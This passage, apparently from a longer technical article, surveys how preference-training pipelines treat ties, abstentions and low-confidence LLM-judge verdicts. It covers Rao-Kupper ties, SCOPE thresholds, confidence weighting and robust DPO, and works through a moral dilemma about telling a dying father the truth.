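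The model trained only on clear pairs usually gave one member of a new tied pair a probability close to 1. The standard deviation of its reward gaps on such pairs was 13.2, compared with 1.3 for the Rao-Kupper version. A team that drops every open moral comparison from training may therefore still get a reward model or policy with strong preferences on open moral questions.

Tied pairs can help even with the ordinary DPO loss if the labels are balanced. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a summary of an ICML paper, describes adding pairs of equally good responses and either choosing the winner at random or including each pair twice with opposite winners. The researchers trained a small Llama model to recommend hotels on data in which irrelevant features, such as the street number, correlated almost perfectly with quality. When they reversed that correlation in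 a test, accuracy was 64 percent. Accuracy on this test rose to 87 percent after they added 30 percent tied pairs that differed sharply in the irrelevant features, and accuracy on ordinary cases stayed at 92 percent.

The result doesn't contradict the losses Chen and colleagues found, because they always labeled the higher-scoring response in a tied pair as the winner and did not test reversed correlations. It also suggests a good use of ties in moral feedback. To train the model to ignore length, a team could write two versions of the same advice to the daughter, equally honest and kind but different in length, and record a tie.

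### What a silent labeller means

*When Labelers Stay Silent*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, argues that many pairs in standard preference datasets differ by less than the labeller can detect. Its method lets labellers stay silent, counts silence as a tie, and sorts the ties into "both good" and "both bad". Several training objectives use these labels to steer the policy towards high-reward responses and limit unreliable updates. With ties modelled this way, small-model labellers produced better-aligned policies than either large models or human experts who had to choose. The method can also use ties implicit in existing datasets, without new labels.

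Separating good ties from bad ones adds information that the Davidson and Rao-Kupper formulas lack, because they depend only on the gap between two scores. If two cruel lies to the father are equally bad, training should make both less likely, but if two considerate answers tie, training should keep both.

But the argument assumes, like Rao and Kupper's threshold, that labellers state no preference because the difference is too small to see. A judge comparing answers to the daughter's question may find that one is much more honest and the other much kinder. Being better at detecting differences in quality would not remove that conflict, and "both good" would record only that each answer is acceptable.

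### Marking every reasonable answer

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) propose having each rater mark every reasonable rating instead of choosing one. The marked ratings form a response set. They use "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a single rater regards several ratings as correct because the instructions have several valid readings.

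An even vote between telling the father and staying silent can come from a real division or from a shared view that both are acceptable. Response sets, in which people mark every option they accept, distinguish the two. If 50 of 100 people accept only telling and the other 50 accept only silence, each option gets 50 marks. If all 100 accept both, and would pick one at random if they had to choose, each option gets 100 marks. Guerdan and colleagues proved that forced choices can't reveal the response sets behind them unless raters have a separate option for every combination, such as a "maybe" for people who accept both "yes" and "no".

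To compare a judge with people, they take the difference between the share of raters who mark each option and the share of the judge's runs that mark it, square it, and add up the results. If all 100 people accept both telling and silence, while the judge accepts only telling in half of its runs and only silence in the other half, the two match perfectly on forced choices. Their response sets differ by (1 − 0.5)² + (1 − 0.5)², or 0.5.

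Guerdan and colleagues tested this on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. Each judge rated every item ten times in each format. When forced to choose, judges differed greatly in how they settled cases where they would accept either answer. On the fluency of summaries, for example, the estimated chance that a judge giving a negative verdict would also have accepted the positive one ranged from 0.10 to 0.53. In the published results, which cover nine commercial models, they found that selecting a judge by its agreement with forced choices could give one that performed 31 percent worse than the judge their method selected. In an earlier version with eight judges, Mistral Small ranked first on toxicity by response sets but seventh by forced choice.

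The human ratings in these datasets were all forced choices, so the researchers simulated the human response sets under a range of assumptions. The reversals show how far forced-choice ratings could mislead a team, but reversals with real raters might be smaller. Teams need not collect both kinds of rating for every item, since 100 items with both worked almost as well as complete response sets. Marking every reasonable option may still take raters more effort than picking one.

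Guerdan and colleagues recommend a clearly defined tie option for comparisons where possible. On moral questions, a response set, in which raters mark every verdict the principles support, would preserve more information. A rater who sees a tie would mark only "neither is better", while one who thinks the principles support either verdict would mark only "A is better" and "B is better". A single tie button would record both answers identically.

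### Ties that contradict one another

If a judge ties response A with B and B with C, it should also tie A with C. Wang and colleagues tested whether judges do this, using responses to general chat questions. They presented each pair in both orders and recorded a tie when the verdicts differed. They then counted the sets of responses that contained a contradiction, either a circle of preferences or two ties without the third tie they imply. With GPT-4o as the judge, 11.7 percent of sets of four and 24.3 percent of sets of five contained a contradiction. For Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 32.4 and 54.7 percent. Most of the contradictions came from ties.

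One remedy is to add the judge's probabilities for a win, a tie and a loss across both presentation orders and choose the verdict with the largest total, which is equivalent to averaging the two orders before choosing. This cut GPT-4o's contradictions in sets of five to 6.0 percent and raised its exact agreement with human-checked verdicts from 78.7 to 81.5 percent. Position bias therefore probably caused many of the original ties.

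Some contradictions would remain even with a perfect judge, because A can tie with B, and B with C, while A beats C. If A leads B by 0.4 and B leads C by 0.4, each comparison gives a probability of 0.60, which is a tie if the tie band runs from 0.40 to 0.60. But A leads C by 0.8, which gives a probability of 0.69, so A wins.

Incomparable responses can produce the same pattern. The judge ties telling with silence, ties silence with a gentler version of telling, and prefers the gentler version to the original. TrustJudge would count this as an error, although the small-improvement argument predicts it. The size of the improvement helps to separate the explanations. With a band that ends at 0.60, two near-ties can add up to a gap of at most 0.81, so the gentler version should beat the original with a probability of no more than 0.69. If the judge prefers it with a probability of 0.90, near-ties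 on one scale can't explain the pattern. The team would still need the small-improvement test's baseline for nearly identical responses before drawing that conclusion.

### Why incomparable responses are not tied

A tie-aware reward model can't represent the pattern either, because it gives each response one score. Suppose the team records the two ties and the one win, and fits Davidson's formula with ν set to 1. The best fit scores the gentler version 1.15 above silence, and silence 1.15 above the original. The model therefore ranks the responses in each tied pair, giving the recorded tie a probability of only 30 percent and a win for the higher-scoring response 53 percent.

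Recording a tie also sets an exchange rate between values. Suppose a reward model scores responses by a weighted sum of their honesty and kindness. Telling has one more unit of honesty than silence, and silence has one more unit of kindness. Telling and silence can tie only if the two weights are equal, so the record implies that one unit of honesty is worth exactly one unit of kindness, which the judge never claimed.

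If the options are incomparable, a second response with two more units of honesty than silence and one fewer unit of kindness may also be neither better nor worse than silence. Recording that as another tie requires kindness to weigh twice as much as honesty. Only weights of zero satisfy both ties. Other comparisons in the data would keep the weights above zero, but each tie of this kind trains the model to give less weight to honesty and kindness in cases where both matter.

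## Letting the judge abstain

Unlike a recorded tie, an abstention doesn't imply that honesty and kindness carry equal weight. But it leaves the comparison without a label, so the team has to decide when the judge should abstain and what to do with the comparison afterwards.

### Coverage, risk and Chow's rule

In selective prediction, the team sets a confidence threshold and the judge answers only when its confidence reaches that threshold. Coverage is the share of comparisons the judge answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. If a judge answers 600 of 1,000 comparisons and gets 48 of them wrong, its coverage is 60 percent and its risk is 8 percent. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers risk.

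The standard rule for choosing the threshold comes from C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970. Suppose a wrong label costs 10 units, a correct one costs nothing, and an abstention costs 2 units of a reviewer's time. If p is the probability that A is better, choosing A costs 10 × (1 − p) on average. That is less than 2 only when p is above 0.80. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the general form for two options, where c is the cost of abstaining divided by the cost of an error:

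choose A if p > 1 − c; choose B if p < c; otherwise abstain

With c at 0.20, a judge that assigns a probability of 0.55 to telling the father (A) should abstain, because the average penalty for choosing A would be 4.5. At 0.88 it should answer, and a rise to 0.96 would not change that decision. If the penalty for abstaining is at least half the penalty for an error, the judge should never abstain.

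The rule needs accurate probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites evidence that the rule performs badly when the probability estimates contain large errors. In Landesberg's test, verdicts with an average token probability of 0.98 were right only 61 percent of the time. At the costs above, answering those comparisons would cost 3.9 on average, nearly twice as much as abstaining, but a judge following the rule would still answer them.

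Chow's rule also assumes that one answer is correct. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to abstain. In novelty rejection, the case is too unlike the training data. In ambiguity rejection, the model can't recover the right answer from the information it has, and more training data may not help. The daughter's question looks like the ambiguous kind, but it may be a more extreme case because the principles may not settle which response is better. If they don't, labelling either one as better misstates them. Either choice then carries a penalty of 10 whatever p is, so the judge should abstain even when p is 0.99.

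### How SCOPE sets the threshold

SCOPE, the method by Badshah and colleagues that scores uncertainty by entropy, sets the threshold by testing the judge on labelled comparisons. It works like this for a team that will accept 10 percent errors:

1. People label a calibration set by choosing the better response in each comparison. The experiments used 1,000 comparisons.
2. The team gives every comparison its entropy score, calculated from the judge's average probability over both orders.
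3. For each possible threshold, the team counts the verdicts with entropy at or below it (m) and the errors among them (w). A threshold passes if w ≤ 0.10 × m − 1.
4. The team adopts the loosest threshold that passes. If none passes, the judge abstains on everything.
5. On new comparisons, the judge answers only when the entropy is at or below the threshold.

A threshold that lets through 500 verdicts passes if at most 49 of them are wrong. The subtracted 1 allows for the next comparison, which can add at most one error. A threshold that lets through fewer than ten verdicts can never pass, and one that lets through exactly ten passes only if all of them are correct.

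This is a conformal method, so it requires no assumptions about how the judge works. It requires only that the new comparisons be exchangeable with the labelled ones, as they would be if the team had drawn both at random from the same pool. Badshah and colleagues present a proof that, under that assumption, the expected error rate stays within the target.

The proof has a gap because it treats the labelled comparisons and the new one as interchangeable even after the team has chosen a threshold to suit the labelled ones. Suppose every verdict has an 11 percent chance of being wrong, whatever its entropy. No threshold can then meet a 10 percent error target, so the judge should always abstain. But if the ten most confident verdicts on the labelled comparisons are all correct, which happens 31 percent of the time, a threshold will pass. The judge will then answer some new comparisons, with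 an error rate of 11 percent.

In the experiments, average error rates did stay below the target:

| Test set | Errors if the judge always answers | Coverage with SCOPE | Errors among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 15.0% | 89.2% | 9.9% |
| MT-Bench | 24.8% | 50.4% | 9.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 22.1% | 46.6% | 9.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 32.6% | 20.0% | 9.4% |
| JudgeBench | 40.0% | 11.4% | 5.9% |

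*Results for the judge Qwen2.5-14B with a target of 10 percent, averaged over 1,000 random splits of the data, from Badshah and colleagues.*

Trusting the judge's own confidence worked much worse. When the team accepted every MT-Bench verdict with a confidence of at least 90 percent, 23.1 percent of them were wrong.

The safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF is the closest of these to moral feedback, and the judge could answer only a fifth of its comparisons. The prompt may partly explain this, since it covered qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth but did not mention harm.

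The target also applies to the accepted verdicts as a whole. Suppose a judge answers 1,000 comparisons, 50 of them moral dilemmas, and gets 25 of the dilemmas and 70 of the others wrong. Its overall error rate is 9.5 percent, which meets the target even though half of its verdicts on dilemmas are wrong. A team that cares about dilemmas needs a separate calibration set for them.

Badshah and colleagues also removed every comparison that people had called a tie. A training team can't do this with new comparisons, because it doesn't yet know which ones people would call ties. Its new data will therefore include ties, which the calibration set lacked, so the exchangeability assumption fails for cases where neither response may be better.

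### Stronger judges and web searches

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, had earlier added a step before abstention. A cheap judge answers if its confidence is high enough and otherwise passes the comparison to a stronger one. The method abstains only if the last judge's confidence is also too low. To measure confidence, the team ran each judge several times with different examples of human preferences in the prompt, to simulate different annotators, and averaged the probabilities.

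The method sets its thresholds using about 500 human labels. Its guarantee is stricter than SCOPE's because it is meant to hold for at least 90 percent of calibration sets, not only on average. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 alone matched human judgments 77.8 percent of the time. With a target of 80 percent agreement, a sequence of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached 80.2 percent on the 77.6 percent of comparisons it judged. This cost about a fifth as much as using GPT-4 throughout.

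Badshah and colleagues report that, at the same 10 percent target, SCOPE answered 25 to 54 percent of comparisons on MT-Bench, while the older method answered 17 to 23 percent. However, they gave the older method a confidence score with only three possible values, whereas Jung and colleagues averaged probabilities, so this result may understate the older method's coverage.

The team that developed SCOPE later added web searches in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026). The judge first checks a factual answer from memory. If it is unsure, it searches the web and tries again under a second threshold. With a 20 percent error target, searching raised one small judge's coverage on a set of open factual questions from 7 to 82 percent. But a search made the judge less certain in 14 to 29 percent of cases. The formal guarantee covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance.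 Because the method chooses the best of many pairs, the paper also reports a more conservative version that corrects for this selection.

A search helps when the judge lacks a fact. It might show how dying patients usually respond to bad news, which bears on whether telling the father is kind, but it can't settle how much kindness should count against honesty.

### Agreement with whom?

All three methods need reference labels, because a team can only count a judge's errors by comparing its verdicts with reference answers. The reference can be the known answer for a factual question, but for the daughter's question it can only be the verdict of some group of people. A guarantee of "at most 10 percent errors" then means at least 90 percent agreement with that group. A team could choose hospice nurses, moral philosophers or a sample of the public, and each choice could give the judge a different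 threshold. Agreement with any of these groups wouldn't show that the accepted verdicts are morally right or follow from the principles.

The meaning of the guarantee also depends on how the team turns votes into labels. Suppose 80 percent of the group would tell the father in every case like this one. If each label comes from one randomly chosen member, a judge that always sides with the majority will contradict 20 percent of the labels and miss a 10 percent error target. The same judge will almost always match the labels if each one is the majority verdict of a large panel. The guarantee looks much stronger with majority labels only because those labels leave out the minority's views.

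Disagreement between labellers can also make the judge abstain on comparisons it could have answered. Badshah and colleagues tested SCOPE after randomly reversing some of the calibration labels. With 20 percent reversed, the error rate against the original labels stayed below the target, but in many of the tests the judge answered almost none of the comparisons. Using single votes from a divided group would put similar contradictions into the calibration set, although real moral disagreement isn't random.

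### Conflicts that a confidence threshold misses

A confidence threshold can't catch a judge that gives a confident verdict on an open question. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, studied this problem in fact-checking, where judges could label a claim as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking evidence. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted it for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The dataset's label was "conflicting", but a panel of three judges answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

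The panel took a side on 18.7 percent of 150 claims labelled as conflicting, and four newer judges did so on 21.3 to 48.0 percent, even though the prompt described the "conflicting" label in detail and gave three examples of its use. Xu then prompted the judges separately to assess whether the evidence pointed both ways. The two judges whose answers passed the study's validity checks identified the conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had taken a side. The rates depend on the dataset's "conflicting" labels, which nobody has independently checked.

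For moral feedback, this is a reason to check for conflicts one principle at a time before asking the judge for a verdict, and to withhold the label when no rule ranks the conflicting principles. Unlike a confidence threshold, this check needs no reference verdict on what the daughter should do.

### Coin flips and kidneys

*Who Gets the Kidney?*, by Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence on moral abstention. It compared nine language models with participants in earlier studies. Each question described two patients who needed the same kidney. In the main set of 14 questions, the patients differed in age, alcohol consumption or number of dependants, and each model answered the whole set 60 times.

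When people and models had to choose a patient, 17.3 percent of the human answers went against the majority's choice. For the eight models with published figures, the rate was between 0.2 and 6.2 percent. The team then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it at roughly similar rates across the questions, but the models seldom used it. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models, though still much less than people.

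The team also replaced the coin with one of four statements: both patients deserve the kidney, neither does, the patients are too similar, or the model needs more information. Models still rarely chose the undecided option, although the wording made some difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. "I need more information" is an abstention, while "too similar" is closer to a tie, and someone might flip a coin to give both patients a fair chance. Since the models avoided all of these options, the exact meaning of the coin flip probably doesn't explain why they avoided it.

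How the models weighed the patients' features may partly explain this. In another experiment, two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever the patients' health or drinking habits. A judge that lets one consideration decide every case will rarely treat a case as close. An AI judge that always puts honesty first would likewise have no reason to abstain in the case of the dying father.

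### Teaching models to hesitate

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues then fine-tuned four open models on decisions by 132 people. Each person had judged 40 pairs of patients, 30 used for training and 10 for testing. When the coin flip was available, fine-tuning raised the models' accuracy in predicting a person's choice from 41–46 percent to 56–66 percent.

None of the models expressed indecision before this training on human decisions. Afterwards they did so in a substantial share of their answers, but usually not in the cases where the person had expressed indecision. More than 60 percent of their indecisive answers came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they expressed no indecision in more than 75 percent of the cases where the person had done so.

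These figures may make the models look worse than they are. The models were given only the descriptions of the patients, with nothing to identify which of the 132 people they were predicting. If a quarter of people would flip a coin on every question, even a model with the correct overall rate couldn't identify which quarter. If it chose coin flips at random, 75 percent of them would fall where the person had made a decision. The best fine-tuned model was also nearly as accurate (65.8 percent) as a small neural network trained only on these data (66.6 percent), so the descriptions may not allow much better predictions.

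A fairer test for an AI judge would compare how often it abstains on each question with the share of people who decline to choose. A judge could do well on that test and still be unable to predict whether any one person would decline.

### Where an abstained comparison can go

When a judge abstains, the obvious next step is human review, but that takes a lot of time. If a judge abstained on 20 percent of the 182,831 comparisons in *Constitutional AI*, people would have to review about 36,600. At three minutes each, that is about 1,830 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person. Five reviewers per comparison would take more than 9,000 hours. Using a single reviewer takes less time but replaces the judge's uncertainty with one person's opinion, and the label won't show that the case was difficult. Papers on abstention can make human review look easier than it is. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*,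 for example, flags uncertain cases for human review but doesn't carry out the review.

A panel of AI judges costs much less, but extra judges help only if they add information. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) proposes using a small set of labelled examples to measure what each judge adds. A team using this method drops judges that duplicate others, adds those that improve the whole panel, and uses specialists only on the kinds of cases where they help. It stops adding judges when the improvement becomes too small. The method also requires reference labels, so on moral questions the team again has to choose whose verdicts count.

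Passing a comparison from judge to judge until one is confident also raises the chance of an unjustified verdict on open questions, which the principles don't settle. Suppose each of three judges has a 20 percent chance of being overconfident about an open question, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of them gives a verdict is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent, so the team would label almost half of its open questions because of a judge's overconfidence. Escalation works well when the stronger judge has relevant information that the weaker one lacks.

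Revising the principles makes sense when many abstentions have the same cause. If 400 of them involve a conflict between honesty and kindness at a deathbed, one new rule could settle them all. Drafting it may take only a few days, but the team also has to find out what else the rule changes and relabel every comparison it affects. Someone needs the authority to make the moral choice. This is a lot of work for a dilemma that occurs only once, and a rule written for one family may be wrong for the next.

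Leaving a comparison unlabeled does almost no harm at this stage, and it is reasonable when the judge's answer changes with the order of the responses and the team doesn't have the resources to ask again. When the principles really do conflict, the harm comes later, because the trained model learns less about such cases.

### How dilemmas disappear from the data

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons, of which 5,000 are moral dilemmas. The judge abstains on 10 percent of the ordinary comparisons and 80 percent of the dilemmas. If the team discards the comparisons on which the judge abstained, 85,500 ordinary comparisons and 1,000 dilemmas remain. Coverage is still 86.5 percent, but the share of dilemmas has fallen from 5 to 1.2 percent.

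Jung and colleagues found a milder version of this effect on Chatbot Arena. They asked three to five people about each comparison and measured the share who agreed with the majority. That share averaged 90.2 percent for the comparisons their method answered and 81.5 percent for those on which it abstained. The two groups of comparisons didn't differ significantly in how similar the paired responses were in length or wording. Abstaining where people disagree more is a good sign in a method for evaluating chatbots, but it also means that discarding the abstentions from training data removes contested comparisons at a higher rate than uncontested ones.

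Abstention can also skew the remaining dilemmas towards one value. Suppose the judge leans towards honesty in half of the 5,000 dilemmas and towards kindness in the other half, but is more often confident when it favours honesty. If honesty wins 800 of the 1,000 remaining dilemmas, the reward model will be trained on data that favours honesty four times out of five, although the judge favoured neither value overall.

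A team can detect this by reporting coverage separately for comparisons where the principles conflict, and by checking which principle wins in the comparisons it keeps. *Who Gets the Kidney?* recommends logging abstentions for human review. If the log also includes the reason for each abstention, the team can retest the comparisons affected by prompt noise and send real conflicts to the people who write the principles.

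## Down-weighting or discarding low-confidence comparisons

A team can make an uncertain comparison count for less in training by keeping the judge's verdict and multiplying the comparison's loss by a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 has the same effect as discarding the comparison.

### Confidence as a weight

In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) weight comparisons by confidence, a method they call confidence-weighted preference optimisation (CW-PO). A small language model, with 125 million or 500 million parameters, trains on 30 percent of a dataset of labelled comparisons and learns to score responses by the Bradley-Terry formula. It then labels the other 70 percent, and a larger model trains on those labels. The small model is therefore a reward model, not a judge that reads written principles.

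Let p be the probability that the small model gives to the response it picks, which is always at least 0.5. The weight is

w = 2(p − 0.5)

This is 0 for an even split, 0.10 for a probability of 0.55 and 0.98 for 0.99. When A is the winner, the weighted DPO loss is

L = −w ln σ(h)

where h is again the reward gap that the policy's probabilities imply.

The weight and the soft label both give a 0.55 verdict for telling the father (A) less influence than a hard label would, but they train the model towards different targets.

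| Treatment of the 0.55 verdict | Push at a gap of 0 | Push at a gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Soft label | 0.05 | −0.33 |
| Hard label with a weight of 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

*Push towards A; a negative number is a push towards B.*

At a gap of 0, the soft label of 0.55 and the weighted hard label have the same effect. At a gap of 2, the soft label narrows the gap, because its target is a gap of 0.20, where the two responses are nearly equal. The weighted hard label still pushes towards A, though weakly, because the low weight only slows the learning.

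A low weight slows learning from a comparison only relative to the other comparisons in the data. Afzali and colleagues trained their larger models with AdamW, an optimiser that scales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so if every comparison had a weight of 0.10, the model would learn about as fast as from ordinary hard labels.

The right treatment depends on the source of the 0.55. If the two responses are close in value, the soft label describes them correctly. If one is clearly better and the judge is bad at seeing it, the soft label wrongly teaches the model that they are nearly equal, and a low weight is better. If the principles don't settle the matter, both treatments teach the model something the principles don't support.

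### How strong the evidence is

Afzali and colleagues measured how often a separate reward model scored the trained model's response above the response from the same model before preference training. They used three datasets: HH-RLHF, Reddit summaries and UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions. Over two pairs of models and three training methods, CW-PO averaged 69.1 percent, compared with 65.8 percent for the datasets' original labels. Afzali and colleagues call those labels human, although the UltraFeedback labels came from GPT-4.

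The paper claims that training on only the most confident 30 percent of the small model's verdicts beat training on all the human labels. This holds against some of the paper's human baselines but not others.

| HH-RLHF data and model | Most confident 30% | Human labels, reported alongside | Human labels, full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, OPT 1.3B | 72.3% | 66.2% | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness, OPT 1.3B | 70.1% | 66.4% | 70.2% |
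| Both, OPT 1.3B | 67.7% | 64.4% | 71.9% |
| Harmlessness, Qwen 7B | 70.6% | 65.1% | 65.7% |
| Helpfulness, Qwen 7B | 58.7% | 54.4% | 58.5% |
| Both, Qwen 7B | 71.3% | 61.8% | 72.7% |

*From Afzali and colleagues.*

Models trained on the confident 30 percent beat the baseline in the third column every time. Compared with models trained on human labels for the full dataset, they did better on harmlessness, about the same on helpfulness and worse on the two combined. The full dataset is larger, but size doesn't explain the difference between the baselines. Elsewhere, the paper reports 71.5 percent for OPT 1.3B trained on human labels for only 70 percent of the combined data. Each result comes from a single run, so chance may account for some of these differences, which are as large as most of the gains.

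Weighting also beat filtering, averaging 72.3 percent against 68.5 percent when only the most confident 30 percent of comparisons were kept. If that result holds up, low-confidence comparisons contain some useful information that is lost when a team discards them.

The scoring is another reason to doubt these results. For HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, the scorer was one of the reward models described in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). Their developers cleaned the training data by keeping labels that two other reward models agreed with and reversing the rest. People who checked a sample agreed with 86 percent of the kept labels and 92 percent of the reversals, so the original labels contained many errors. But the small models in CW-PO matched only about 64 percent of the human labels on the combined HH-RLHF data. Policies trained on their verdicts may have scored well because the verdicts were better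 than the human labels, or because reward models share some preferences that people do not.

None of the three datasets consists of moral dilemmas. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) points out that Anthropic excluded ties from HH-RLHF, along with any comparison where the crowdworker chose the weakest level of preference. The low-confidence comparisons in these experiments are therefore mostly ones that a person found fairly clear but a very small model did not.

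CW-PO's weights may also fail to identify disputed comparisons. The weight is twice the distance of p from 0.5, a measure that did no better than guessing when Zhang and colleagues used it to find disputed pairs. In one of their models, the average probability for the preferred response was 0.79 where annotators agreed on a winner and 0.66 where most called a tie, which gives average weights of 0.58 and 0.32. Weighting would reduce the influence of ties, but disputed pairs would get weights close to those of pairs annotators agreed on.

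### Treating doubt as random error

Other methods assume that the judge has a true preference and that some labels record the opposite by accident. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) compares two of these methods, both of which use a single error rate, ε, for the whole dataset.

Label smoothing is conservative DPO with the same soft label, 1 − ε, for every comparison. With ε at 0.1, the target gap is 2.2 whether the judge's probability was 0.55 or 0.99. This limits the damage from wrong labels but also weakens the right ones.

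Robust DPO (rDPO), which Chowdhury and colleagues propose, corrects for the errors instead:

L = [(1 − ε) ℓ(A) − ε ℓ(B)] / (1 − 2ε)

Here A is the recorded winner, ℓ(A) is the ordinary DPO loss, and ℓ(B) is the loss if the label had been B. When ε is 0.1, this equals 1.125 ℓ(A) − 0.125 ℓ(B). If A is truly better, nine labels in ten are A and one is B. Averaged over the ten, the ℓ(B) terms cancel and leave exactly ℓ(A), the same loss as if every label had been correct.

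To achieve this, the rDPO correction adds ε / (1 − 2ε) to the push of a hard label, whereas smoothing subtracts ε. If a team took the judge's 0.55 to mean that 45 percent of such labels are wrong, the correction would add 4.5. At a gap of 2, a single label for telling the father would then have a push of 4.6 towards telling, compared with 0.01 under CW-PO. Greater doubt therefore increases a label's push under rDPO but reduces it under CW-PO.

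Chowdhury and colleagues tested the correction in an experiment designed to satisfy its assumption. They trained a small model to write positive film reviews, kept only pairs in which one review clearly scored higher, and reversed 40 percent of the labels at random. After 1,000 training steps, the average reward was 0.99 with rDPO, the same as with clean labels. It was 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.83 with smoothing. When they trained a separate reward model first, the averages were 0.94 with the correction, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.78 with neither.

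By their analysis, the correction multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about 1 / (1 − 2ε)², where ε is the error rate. That factor is 25 at an error rate of 0.4 and 100 at 0.45. At 0.5, the denominator in the loss is zero and the labels carry no information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, puts most real annotation noise between 0.05 and 0.2.

### Why the assumption fits prompt noise but not principle conflict

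Prompt noise can behave like random error. Suppose the judge favours telling the father, but one wording in five reverses its verdict. If the team draws a wording at random for each of 100 similar comparisons, about 80 labels will favour telling and 20 will oppose it. With ε at 0.2, the correction treats this split like 100 labels for telling, which is what the judge would have given without the wordings that reverse its verdict.

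Position bias can also act like random error if the team randomises the order of the responses, because the bias then helps each response equally often. The bias can be large. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second response more than 60 percent of the time, while people chose it almost exactly half the time. Randomising the order doesn't have this effect on a preference for length, because the judge favours the longer response in either position.

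When principles conflict, the minority labels reflect a different principle rather than judge error. Suppose the team draws one principle for each of 100 comparisons like the daughter's, honesty for 55 and kindness for 45, and the judge applies each one correctly. It produces 55 labels for telling and 45 for silence. If the team sets ε at 0.45, the correction treats the 45 kindness labels as errors and trains the model as if all 100 labels had favoured telling, whereas soft labels would have preserved the 55–45 split.

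The labels alone don't distinguish noise from conflict between principles. Chowdhury and colleagues tune ε by cross-validation, which can find the rate that works best on held-out data but cannot show that the overridden labels were wrong. Before choosing a loss, a team therefore needs to separate noise from conflict by varying the prompt and checking each principle on its own.

A single error rate is unrealistic even for noise, because an awkward wording reverses close verdicts more often than clear ones. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate ε for each comparison. Their estimate uses the lengths of the two responses, how predictable the model finds the text, and the model's own reward gap. The loss is

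L = −ln[(1 − ε) σ(h) + ε (1 − σ(h))]

When ε is 0.45, the push towards the recorded winner is 0.05 at a gap of 0 and 0.02 at a gap of 2, which is close to the effect of CW-PO's weight. The push disappears when ε is 0.5 and reverses above that, so the model learns the opposite of the label.

This reversal is useful if the label is a mistake. But Xu and colleagues also assume that there is one true preference, which distraction or tampering corrupts. A long, unusual response is harder to judge, so a careful verdict in its favour could look like a probable error. Most disagreement in general preference data comes from differences in taste and interpretation, so reversing such labels would often replace one person's considered view with another's.

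### The case for discarding

If the order of the responses determines the label on the daughter's comparison, discarding that comparison keeps the model from learning an arbitrary rule. Discarding is also simple and requires no assumption about how errors arise.

Tests on general data often favour down-weighting or discarding low-confidence comparisons. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on half of a dataset and measured their loss on the other half, repeating this three times. Removing the comparisons with the highest loss raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of everyday instructions, by 9 to 16 percent over ordinary DPO. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40 percent did not help, so the comparisons were not mainly mislabelled. The best share of the data to keep rose from 64 percent for a model with 3 billion parameters to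 81 percent for one with 14 billion, which suggests that some comparisons were too difficult for the smaller model.

Gao and colleagues' filter removes labels with high loss rather than low confidence, so it discards surprising labels before evenly balanced ones. If the model gives each response a probability of 0.50, the loss is 0.69 whichever wins. If it gives the recorded winner only 0.10, the loss is 2.3. On moral questions, the surprising labels would include clear verdicts for an unpopular view.

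Filtering on the judge's own scores comes closer to discarding doubtful verdicts. *COIG-P* (2025), which presents a Chinese preference dataset, describes dropping pairs whose AI-assigned scores were close. Results generally improved as the minimum score difference rose to 2.0, then declined at higher thresholds. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), which presents a model trained to evaluate other models' answers, compares filtered data with random samples of the same size. Filtering helped greatly on some datasets and much less on others.

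### What a model learns without the contested cases

The closest experiment on value-laden data suggests the opposite. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. About three people rated each of 1,761 responses. The team trained seven models with DPO on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement among raters in five ways, and had GPT-4o mini score the toxicity of the models' responses from 0 to 1.

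| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Only responses with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

*Pooled over seven models, from Ali and colleagues.*

Discarding the disputed responses removed most of the benefit, but raters disagreed on about 85 percent of the responses, so only around 260 unanimous ones remained. Ali and colleagues did not train on a random set of that size, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from removing contested cases and how much from having fewer examples. The comparison between average and majority ratings is fairer because both use one rating for each response. The average, which keeps some of the disagreement, did clearly better.

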